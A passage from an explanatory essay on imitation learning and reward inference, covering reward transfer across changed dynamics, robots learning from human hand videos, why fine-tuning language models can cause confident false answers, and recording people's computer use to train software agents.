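The function h captures the shaping, and the learner uses only g in the new environment. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant. For the robot, g would give the dock 1 point more than the hall, and h would serve as Φ.

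They also prove a more general result. If the true reward and the inferred reward both depend only on the state, and the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour in the old environment, then the inferred reward leads to the right policy under any dynamics. The proof requires that chains of linked states connect every state to every other in the old environment, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some third state.

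The reverse also holds for rewards that depend on states and actions. In a building where both buttons lead to the same room, the robot's true reward gives no reason to prefer either. A reward that scored the buttons differently would create a preference, so it can't be right under all dynamics. Fu and colleagues make the same claim for rewards that also depend on the next state. That seems too strong, because the robot that recalculates its bonus does the right thing however the buttons are wired.

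In a test on randomly generated environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and did as well as possible after the dynamics changed. The version that also scored actions did only slightly better than random behaviour.

A state-only reward can't represent a demonstrator's preferences about actions, such as wanting to reach the dock with as few button presses as possible. The restriction can also hurt performance when the body and environment stay the same. On an ordinary simulated cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions.

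### Giving the reward to a different body

Swapping the wires changes what the buttons do, but the robot still has the same two buttons. If its replacement has a joystick instead, the shaped reward and a copied policy are both useless without a correspondence between buttons and joystick movements. A reward for being in the dock doesn't need that correspondence, as long as the new robot's sensors can distinguish the dock from the hall.

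Imitation can gain some of the same advantage by comparing states instead of actions. In *Inspiration Learning through Preferences*, Baram and Mannor (2019) give the example of a person lifting a box. A robot hanging from the ceiling or an arm on a desk could achieve the same result with quite different movements. Baram and Mannor call this *inspiration learning* and limit it to tasks where only the effect on the surroundings matters, which excludes teaching a robot to dance.

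Baram and Mannor's method, like Torabi and colleagues' adversarial imitation from observation, uses a classifier to reward state transitions that look like the expert's. Because the classifier keeps changing during training, the reward for the same action changes too. In one version, they therefore replace the classifier's score with a rank, the share of available actions that score no higher. If four actions score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the one with 0.6 gets a reward of 0.75, and it still gets 0.75 if the classifier later halves all the scores.

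Baram and Mannor tested the method with several pairs of action sets, using between 1 and 20 demonstrations. In one task, a car had to merge into a roundabout with both courteous and aggressive drivers. The demonstrator could steer and accelerate by any amount, while the learner could choose only from a short list of fixed shifts in position, but it learned to merge competently. In another task, the demonstrator controlled a one-legged hopper with a continuous range of commands, and the learner had to keep the hopper from falling with only seven fixed commands. Baram and Mannor count learning with so few actions from a demonstrator with continuous ones among their surprising results.

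The experiments also included three Atari games. When the demonstrator played with ready-made sequences of moves and the learner had only single moves, the learner matched the demonstrator in every game. When this was reversed, the learner did slightly worse than one with the same moves as the demonstrator, probably because the ready-made sequences didn't fit what the demonstrator had done.

So a learner can imitate a demonstrator whose set of actions differs from its own, but these were fairly easy cases. Baram and Mannor made the hopper's seven commands by grouping the demonstrator's own, so the two sets of actions were similar by design. The demonstrator's and learner's states also came from the same simulator. Baram and Mannor suspect this is crucial, because the classifier could otherwise tell the demonstrator from the learner by how the pictures look.

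This approach would fail in the altered maze. A learner rewarded for reproducing the demonstrator's transitions would still try to pass the wall on the left. To go round on the right, it needs the information that the goal matters and the route doesn't, which is contained in a good state-only reward but not in a list of the states the demonstrator visited.

### When a small mistake about the person becomes a large one

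Inferring such a reward from a person's behaviour requires a model of how the person's reward determines their behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) analyses what happens when that model is wrong. A person with the true reward R* behaves according to a rule g, but the algorithm assumes a different rule, f, and looks for a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). The paper determines exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard models before the algorithm draws faulty conclusions. It treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish small errors from large ones.

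Comparing the numbers in two reward functions is a poor measure of error. If R is 0.001 in the dock and 0 in the hall, then R and −R are almost identical numerically, but they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use measures that avoid this problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they warn that mild errors in the behavioural model can badly distort the reward.

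Reward shaping shows how even a slightly wrong discount factor can do this. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.89, but the algorithm assumes 0.9. The algorithm can't tell the true reward R from R + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), whatever Φ is, because it regards the extra terms as harmless shaping. But those terms are equal to

[0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

At the demonstrator's discount factor, only the part in square brackets is harmless. If Φ is −1,000 for the dock and 0 for the hall, the remaining part adds a penalty of 10 to every step that ends in the dock, far more than the 1 point the dock earns. The resulting reward fits all the demonstrations under the algorithm's assumptions, but anyone who used it with the correct discount factor would conclude that the robot should avoid the dock.

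The reward is so far off because the demonstrations put no limit on the size of Φ. A designer could impose a limit, or allow only rewards that depend only on the state, and either restriction could exclude this reward. But the designer would need some other reason to believe that the restriction is true of the person. A behavioural clone doesn't use a discount factor, so it would keep pressing green, which would be correct until someone swapped the wires.

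### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Having the expert demonstrate the same task under different conditions also reduces the ambiguity. If the expert works in the building with the swapped wires as well, they press red there, and the reward that favours green no longer fits. In this small example, the two sets of demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, provided the learner knows how noisy the expert's choices are.

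Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour studied the general case in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A reward learned from one expert in one environment can't transfer exactly to all nearby environments unless the designer narrows the class of possible rewards, as Fu and colleagues did. With two experts, transfer improves the more the dynamics of their environments differ.

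Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert should demonstrate. It looks for environments that would reveal parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for acting well elsewhere. They tested this on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In one group of training environments, any two environments differed by a similar amount, while in the other, some pairs were much more alike than others.

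| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation with one policy for all environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, learner chooses | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the demonstrations came from a single environment, inferring a reward worked less well than copying the policy. This conflicts with the simple version of Ng and Russell's claim but agrees with the ant and maze results, because Villin and colleagues' rewards could also depend on actions. In the evenly varied group, most of the improvement came from the variety of environments, which helped imitation almost as much as it helped IRL. In the unevenly varied group, only the learner that chose its environments well did much better than plain cloning.

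In a test with 100 random mazes, the learner often made the surprising choice to ask for demonstrations in mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. With 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose, the learner did as well as one that had 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in rotation.

The expert in these tests was a program whose degree of randomness the learner knew. Villin and colleagues also prove that if the expert falls short of this model, the extra error in their guarantee is only proportional to the shortfall. This result is much milder than Skalse and Abate's, probably in part because Villin and colleagues limit the size of the reward in advance, which can exclude values like −1,000. They also mention 2025 work by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, who accept that several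 rewards fit and choose one that is robust to the ambiguity.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors carry over when a reward inferred in one environment is used in another. For example, a company might record drivers on a closed test track and want a policy for city streets. The obvious method infers the reward from the track data and treats it as fixed when planning for the streets, so errors from the track pass directly into the street policy. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. For one important type of error, this removes the part of the effect that grows in direct proportion to the error. Other errors, such as those from too little data about the streets, remain.

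Like Villin and colleagues, they assume that the old and new environments have the same states and actions, so their results don't cover a learner with different controls. Many rewards fit the track data, so they also have to choose one to transfer, which they do by fixing in advance the average reward that some reference policy earns in each state. For the robot with two buttons, a designer might assume that pressing green is worth 0 in both rooms. Only one reward then fits the demonstrations, and it keeps the robot in the hall after the wires change.

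## Robots that learn from human hands

A robot that learns to pour coffee by watching a person can't take the same actions as its teacher. Its designers therefore face the correspondence problem, as in Price and Boutilier's grid example, but they have to match movements of arms and fingers rather than the grid's four moves.

### A hand and a gripper

A basic robot gripper has two jaws that open and close. In *EgoWAM* (2026), an action for each robot arm is seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Software that tracks a human hand on video follows about 20 points on the palm and fingers. Some robots have hands with fingers, but these can still differ from a person's in size, strength and number of joints.

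Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it grips. A hand lifting a full coffee pot looks much like one lifting an empty pot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026), videos from phones strapped to people's foreheads don't capture the exact torque, force and grip that a robot hand needs. A person can feel the handle start to slip and tighten their grip before any movement is visible in the video.

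*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that the robots in its data moved mostly within a small area around a fixed workstation, while people covered a much wider one. 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 recorded movement sequences, but 100 hours of robot data contained only about 8,000, because the arms moved slowly and often stood idle.

The camera images also differ. A camera on a person's head turns whenever the person looks at something else, and it shows fingers where the robot's camera will show metal jaws.

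Engineers can reduce some of these differences by changing what the demonstrator does. For some of the recordings in *EgoWAM*, people deliberately matched the robot's movements, height and viewpoint. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people wore small wrist cameras like those on the robot, which helped in two tasks out of four. Christiano similarly proposed that the human expert should slow down until the robot can keep up.

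### Driving the robot by hand

In teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls, the robot follows, and a computer records the robot's movements along with the camera images. The data are already in the robot's action space, so the robot can learn by behavioural cloning. Christiano suggested remote control for the same reason, and roboticists use it widely. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperation is clumsy because the person often can't feel what the robot is touching.

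Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco company Encord, can spend eight hours a day operating mechanical arms to pour the same cup of coffee. He told the Los Angeles Times that he deletes attempts in which he spills. This keeps mistakes out of the training data, but it removes examples of what to do when a pour starts to go wrong, so it can make covariate shift worse.

Encord charges customers up to $1,000 per hour for training data, but that price is not the cost of recording, and Encord also films people working with their own hands. The labour needed to record demonstrations is easier to compare. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperating a robot takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, compared with about 45 minutes for one person filming their own hands. People also finish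 each task sooner with their own hands, so a person-hour yields 214 demonstrations rather than 38.

Some of the recordings are unusable. *SiMDex* (2026) kept 12.4 hours of teleoperation, about half of the total recorded. Much of the rest came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning to control the robot.

The data that is kept can also be too narrow. Ma and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and use a stamp. One version started from a general video-generating model and then learned only from robot demonstrations of these tasks. It succeeded in 40% of trials with objects it had seen in training and in none with unfamiliar objects.

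### From tracked fingers to robot joints

Retargeting computes the robot movements that correspond to a person's tracked movements. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering 6,015 tasks and more than 43,000 objects. The main robot had hands with 22 joints.

Software first estimates how the camera moved, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand. It then locates 21 points on each hand. For the arm, the action is the change in the wrist's position and orientation since the start of a short sequence,

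ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

where Wₜ describes the wrist at time t. If a person moves the wrist 20 centimetres forward and tilts it to pour, the robot learns to move its own wrist 20 centimetres forward and tilt it, wherever it starts.

The fingers need more calculation because the robot's differ from the person's. In a basic form of retargeting, the computer looks for the joint angles q that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − fᵢ(q)‖²

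where xᵢ is a tracked point on the person's hand and fᵢ(q) is where the matching point on the robot's hand would be. It considers only angles that the robot's joints can reach. The designer still has to choose which points matter. If the robot's fingers are longer than the person's, copying the angles preserves the shape of the hand but may put the fingertips past the bottle cap they are meant to turn. Copying the fingertip positions puts them on the cap with the joints bent differently.

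Zheng and colleagues used the retargeted movements to train a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, covering 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot had performed in front of matching cameras. Finally, they trained it on teleoperated demonstrations of the test tasks: 20 of rolling up a shirt, and 100 each of sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

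The finished model's average success rate was 54% higher than that of a model without this pretraining. On most tasks, pretraining on the human videos alone helped more than training on the smaller set of matched recordings. Using both worked best. After training on the matched recordings, which included some folding, the model needed only one robot demonstration to reach success rates of up to 88% at folding shirts.

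A robot with three-fingered hands also benefited. Its success rate rose by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried. The model had learned from movements designed for a hand with 22 joints, so it must have learned something more general than finger positions. It still needed a small added network to translate its output for the three-fingered hand.

### Rewarding progress

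Another approach uses the videos only to judge the robot's progress and lets the robot find its own movements. Kevin Zakka, Andy Zeng and colleagues introduced an influential version, cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, in *XIRL* (2021). They used videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task, such as sweeping blocks into a target area. An agent with a long stick can push all the blocks at once, while one with a short stick has to push them one at a time.

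A neural network φ turns each video frame into a list of numbers. To train it, the computer picks a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in another video, and then looks for the frame in the first video most similar to that one. The network does well if this search leads back to the starting frame. A frame with two blocks in the target area should therefore match other frames at the same stage, whoever is holding the stick. The reward in state s is

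r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average of φ over the last frames of the videos, when the task is finished, and κ sets the scale. Suppose that φ gives a single number, equal to the number of blocks in the target area, and that g is 3 and κ is 1. The reward then rises from −9 to −4, −1 and 0 as a robot with a short stick brings in the blocks. A robot with a long stick goes straight from −9 to 0.

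In simulation, this reward worked for agents whose shape had not appeared in the training videos. It also helped a simulated robot learn from videos of real people. Like the state-only reward for the damaged ant, it doesn't depend on actions, so it doesn't require a mapping from hand movements to gripper movements.

But the robot has to practise, and it can practise for a long time without improving. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained to hammer a nail. With a reward only for success, it never learned. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned an awkward technique in 50 hours. When the researchers also provided 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used the hammer better. The demonstrations helped even though the researchers already knew how to measure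 progress.

### One model for people and robots

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, treated people as one more kind of robot. They took a vision-language-action model already trained on a large, varied collection of robot data and trained it further on equal shares of human video and robot data. The human video totalled only 14 hours.

Their software estimated the path of each hand from the palm, middle finger and ring finger. It didn't detect when the person was gripping something, because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open. The robot learned to close its gripper from robot data alone.

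In each test, only the human video showed the new home, object or rule that the robot had to deal with:

| Task | What only the human video showed | Further training on robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
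| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The last two rows show how many objects or eggs the robot put in the right place. Without the human video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it chose the carton at random. It learned which egg went in which carton from the human video.

The improvement depended on how varied the model's earlier robot data was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models trained on different shares of the scenes and tasks in that data. Human video didn't help models trained without the robot data or with only a quarter of its variety. On the dresser task, it didn't help at half the variety either, and may have done harm. It helped clearly from three quarters upwards, and most when the earlier data included other kinds of robots. The robot data contained no sorting, so adding more of it didn't teach the robot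 to sort eggs, but it did make the robot much better at learning to sort from people.

Kareer and colleagues also looked at how the models represented the two kinds of recording internally. With little robot data, human and robot recordings formed separate groups, which overlapped more as the variety increased. That fits the idea that the model had learned to recognise the same activity in different bodies, though something else could have caused both the overlap and the better results.

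For the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of new data from the robot itself. For clearing the table, the robot's own data did much better, scoring 65% against 25% for human video, on a measure that evidently differs from the one in the results table above. On that task, 7.45 hours of data from a different model of robot arm also helped, but less than the robot's own data. Human video may therefore be about as useful for training this robot as data from a robot with a different arm.

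Tracking hands requires good video, but a model can also learn its own action codes, as Seonghyeon Ye and colleagues showed with LAPA in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024). One network compares two frames and chooses a code from a fixed list, and a second network has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. If a hand moves a cup to the left, the code has to carry that information because the earlier frame doesn't. As with other latent actions, a model then learns to produce the codes, and a small amount of robot data links them to real commands.

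LAPA learned useful behaviour even when all its pretraining videos showed human hands. Nobody has to define a correspondence between human and robot actions in advance, but the codes don't necessarily describe what the hands do. When a person wearing a head camera looks up, the whole picture changes, and a code may record that movement but not a finger pressing a switch.

### More hours, more homes

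People can film their own hands almost anywhere. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send the company Micro1 more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data amounts to about 20,000 hours. Micro1's contractors film that many hours in four days. A vice president at Micro1 thinks robots will probably need billions of hours, and at the current rate one billion would take more than 500 years. The founder of another company told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable.

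Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of data from many kinds of robots. Both were world-action models, which predict the coming video as well as the robot's actions. Both then learned 15 tasks from 100 robot demonstrations each. Their errors in predicting the robot's actions on these tasks were close, at 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. On 25 tasks that neither model had trained on, the error was 0.0204 after human video and 0.0254 after robot data. Using more human video in pretraining reduced the error on new tasks, but using more robot data did not.

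Ma and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the human data, since laboratory robots repeat a limited set of tasks in a limited set of places. The same number of hours also contained many more human demonstrations than robot ones, so the comparison does not show that a single human demonstration is more useful than a robot one.

In trials with a real robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones. The model it was compared with, which had neither this pretraining nor any on robot data, scored 40% and 0%. The trials show that human video is much better than no pretraining of this kind, but not that it beats robot data on a real robot. The paper's summary wrongly presents the gains as if they came from a comparison with robot pretraining.

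Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Using all the human video instead of 1% reduced the error in predicting where a real robot's wrist would move by 20.2% for a vision-language-action model and 18.8% for a world-action model. The errors for turning the wrist and placing the fingertips did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that hand-tracking errors and differences between human and robot bodies limit what the model can learn about these finer movements.

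They also tested both models on simulated kitchen tasks, after further training on robot data. The first model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and the second's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes, and either could be due to chance.

Variety also helped in this study. Models trained on a single collection of human video had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of models trained on about the same amount of mixed video, though Yuan and colleagues say that differences in the robot training also contributed. Detailed descriptions of each action worked better than two-word labels, and clips that showed a complete action worked better than clips that didn't.

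Larger experiments have continued the trend. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites Dyna-2, a project that used a million hours of human video and reported that more video improved predictions of unfamiliar robots' actions.

### What a robot can take from a person

Steinhardt and Evans expected human policies to transfer poorly because people and machines have different actions. None of these robots strictly copies a person's actions, which would mean contracting muscles. Engineers first describe the behaviour in terms that suit both bodies, such as a path for the wrist, or let the model find such a description. How well the behaviour transfers depends on how detailed the description has to be.

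Goals transfer best, since any machine that can put an egg in a carton can follow the rule for sorting eggs. The robot learned that rule by imitation, without anyone inferring a reward function, so a policy can carry this kind of information as well as a reward can.

The order of steps also transfers, but it is not enough. On two tasks, the robot in Kareer and colleagues' study first wrote the next step in words and then chose the movements for it. When only the part that wrote the steps had learned from human video, it would write an instruction to get a spice bottle, but the robot would reach for one already on the tray. When only the part that chose the movements had learned from human video, the robot picked up a bottle but kept generating the instruction to pick one up. The robot did best when both parts had learned from human video.

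Wrist paths transfer well enough to be useful, but the evidence on fingers is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent improvement in predicting finger movements, while Zheng and colleagues' robot got better at unscrewing caps and using a syringe. Zheng and colleagues had more than ten times as much human video, and also had matched recordings for which people wore motion-tracking gloves. Their success rates also don't show where the improvement came from. Human video may have taught the robot to bring its hand to the right place, and the robot demonstrations may have taught it how to use its fingers once there.

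Every study used robot data at some stage, except possibly one:

| Study | Human recordings | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | A large, varied collection, then half of the further training |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours, then about 50 | 4 hours, then 20 or 100 demonstrations per task |
| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | 100 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks |
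| *EgoWAM* | Small matched sets and a large general one | 300 to 360 demonstrations per task |
| *EgoLoAF* | Demonstrations of four tasks | None in the last stage of training |

The first two rows seem to conflict because the two studies used human video for different purposes. Kareer and colleagues wanted the robot to learn something from people that no robot had demonstrated, and had only 14 hours of video to teach it. They found the video useless to a model with little robot experience. Zheng and colleagues began with human video and added only a little robot data, but they showed their robot each test task through demonstrations with its own arms, so the human video only had to make those demonstrations easier to learn from.

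*EgoLoAF* (2026) comes closest to doing without robot data. In it, a humanoid robot called the G1 learned its final tasks from human demonstrations alone. It scored an average of 73.1 over four tasks, against 74.4 for a version that learned them from the same amount of teleoperation. On a task that involved grasping, walking, squatting, putting something in a cabinet and closing the door, the scores were 65.8 and 66.0. The G1 has a camera in its head, two arms and two legs, so human movements need much less translation than they would for a two-jawed gripper on a bench.

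## Software agents that learn from human text and computer use

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans doubted that books and videos would be easy to learn from, partly because a software agent would never perform most of the actions in them. They thought data from websites such as Facebook was more promising. Such a website can store what is on a user's screen along with each click and scroll, and the same data can be recorded for any task people do on a computer. Developers have since trained software agents on all these kinds of data. Text has been much more useful than Steinhardt and Evans suggested, because it also records the actions of the people who wrote it.

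### Writing as a recorded action

A language model trained on a novel learns from the novelist's actions, which consist of writing one word after another. If a character in the novel makes coffee, a program that can only send text can't copy her, but it can write every word the novelist wrote.

Writing can be described as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word (in practice a token, which may be only part of a word). The transition function adds the word to the text. Training on a very large collection of text is then behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. The learner doesn't need action recognition, because the text already records the writer's actions. It doesn't need a correspondence either, because it writes with the same words.

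People don't usually call this imitation learning. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning copies people but goes by other names. For example, object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures, and translation systems copy translators.

Text omits some of the work people did to write it. A historian may spend an hour in an archive between writing "The bridge opened in" and writing the year, but on the page the year follows immediately. A model can also write a year there without looking it up, and the text doesn't show that the historian had to do any research.

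### The librarian's bridges

After learning from a large body of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates a smaller set of good answers to questions. Suppose a librarian writes such answers to questions about when bridges opened, looking up every bridge and always giving the right decade. The model can already give the right decade for 60 bridges in 100. For the other 40, it can only narrow the opening to ten equally likely decades.

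For an unfamiliar bridge, a model that gives each decade a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If it moves half the probability to "I don't know", each decade gets 5% and the loss rises to ln 20, or 3.00 nats. The librarian never writes "I don't know", so training drives the probability of that answer towards zero.

The model then gets 100 new questions of the same kind. It names a decade every time. Its answers are correct for the 60 bridges it has information about and for four of the others. The remaining 36 are false but worded as confidently as the correct ones. If the librarian had had only the model's information, she would have written "I don't know" 40 times, and a model that copied her would have made no false statements.

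The librarian and the model have the same action space, and the model imitates her as well as it can with the information it has. It makes false statements because she has information that it lacks. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of the closed café, it was the learner who had the extra information.

### An imitator that trusts its own guesses

A guess can also mislead the model that made it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told.

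The expert opens each box half the time, so the model picks one at random when it acts. Whoever opened a box in the recordings found the prize, so the model then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize too, although the correct probability is 50%.

Let θ be the fact that the expert knows and the model doesn't, a the action and o what happens next. If the model treats its own action like one of the expert's, its belief about θ becomes

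P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), treats the choice of box as evidence about where the prize is. That is right for the expert, whose choice depended on θ, but wrong for the model, whose choice didn't. The correct belief leaves this factor out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, marks an action as an intervention, which provides no evidence about what caused it. The model can still learn from the effects of its action.

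Ortega and colleagues also tried a longer task, with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A somewhat erratic expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. With the correct formula, its belief that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8%

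With the other formula, it becomes

0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

After losing, the imitator is more confident in machine 3 than before it played. In one run with the mistaken formula, it played machine 3, which was not the best, in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It also settled on a wrong machine in another run, but found the best one in the third. With the correct formula, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs with each formula are only an illustration, but they agree with the calculation.

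A conversation with a language model mixes a person's words with the model's own. If the model has guessed that a bridge opened in the 1930s, it may treat its own sentence as if it were written by someone who had looked up the date, and then describe the bridge's typical 1930s ironwork. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly announces cheeseburgers, is corrected twice by a customer, and returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small if the person's words contain most of the information the model needs, and serious if those words are vague.

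Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows θ says at each point what they would have done. This resembles DAgger but addresses a different problem. DAgger has little advantage over plain cloning if the learner can predict the expert exactly, but even exact predictions don't remove the mistake about θ. A fixed set of recordings can't provide these corrections, even if it contains every possible sequence of events, unless the designer makes assumptions about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

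### What happens when developers change the answers

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the remedy that the librarian example suggests. The researchers found the training questions that a model couldn't already answer correctly and replaced their answers with "I don't know". After training on these, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When it was trained on the original answers instead, 43.0% of its answers were right, and this fell to 38.8% with longer training. Longer training didn't cause a similar drop with the new answers.

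The cautious model gave fewer right answers overall (61.8% of 58.7%, or about 36% of all the questions), but also far fewer wrong ones.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to longer answers. They started with Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, and 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. For each factual claim in the volunteers' answers, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen answered each twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions led to an answer that supported it and no more than two led to one that contradicted it. About a fifth of the claims failed this test. The other model then rewrote the answers without the failed claims, or wrote a refusal if too little was left.

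The researchers asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Model | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Trained on the rewritten answers | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's own finished version | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

The rewritten answers reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but also halved the number of supported ones. Almost all the refusals were about people on whom the ordinary model had made things up. Alibaba's version refused about as often but made more than twice as many supported claims, so a model can be cautious without losing so many of them. That version had much more training, of several kinds, and the comparison doesn't show which kinds helped.

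The librarian example is only part of the explanation. Besides teaching a model to guess about unfamiliar things, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make it lose facts it had already learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small models on 8,000 facts the models had already learned and 8,000 they hadn't. On other facts the models had learned before this training, accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 95.8% after training only on familiar facts.

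If a habit of always answering were the cause, the names of the unfamiliar things shouldn't matter. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and gave some realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The codes caused almost no such errors, even with a million new facts. They conclude that new facts mainly damage old ones that the model stores in a similar way. When they penalised the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, the loss of accuracy shrank from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

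This experiment counts only wrong answers to questions the model could once answer, while the librarian example is about questions it never could. Both effects can occur in the same model. Other experiments also show damage to old knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly harms its recall of those it already knew, and that mixing old material into training only partly prevents this. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the errors spread to unrelated questions, most severely when a whole type of knowledge was new to the model. *PRISM* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained on facts it had stored only weakly gave generic, plausible answers even where it had the right knowledge.

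### Recording people at their computers

OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions by searching the web, and gave its human demonstrators the same action space as the model. In their 2021 paper, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues describe a text-based browser with a few commands, such as searching, following a link and quoting a passage. People answered questions using these commands, and the model learned from about 6,000 of their attempts.

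Newer agents use the same screen, mouse and keyboard as people. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that runs in the background on a person's own computer. It records a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the operating system's internal description of the buttons and text fields. They used it to collect 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. They asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five.

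One task can produce thousands of events, so a program condenses them. It merges key presses into typed text, adds up the turns of the scroll wheel and ignores the path of the mouse between clicks. The resulting list contains actions such as "click here", "type this" and "press Ctrl and C", all of which the agent can perform. The agent also has an action for declaring the task finished, which people don't need because they simply stop.

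The program pairs each action with a picture of the screen. For a click, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, because in the last frame before the click the cursor is already on the button. A clone trained on that last frame could learn to click wherever the cursor is, much as the driving clone learned to brake when the dashboard light was on.

These are almost exactly the data that Steinhardt and Evans had in mind, but at first they were not much use. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on about 27,000 recordings, some of them unpublished, using only pairs of screens and actions. The agent completed 4.4% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs on a real Ubuntu desktop and uses a script to check each result.

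### The missing reasons

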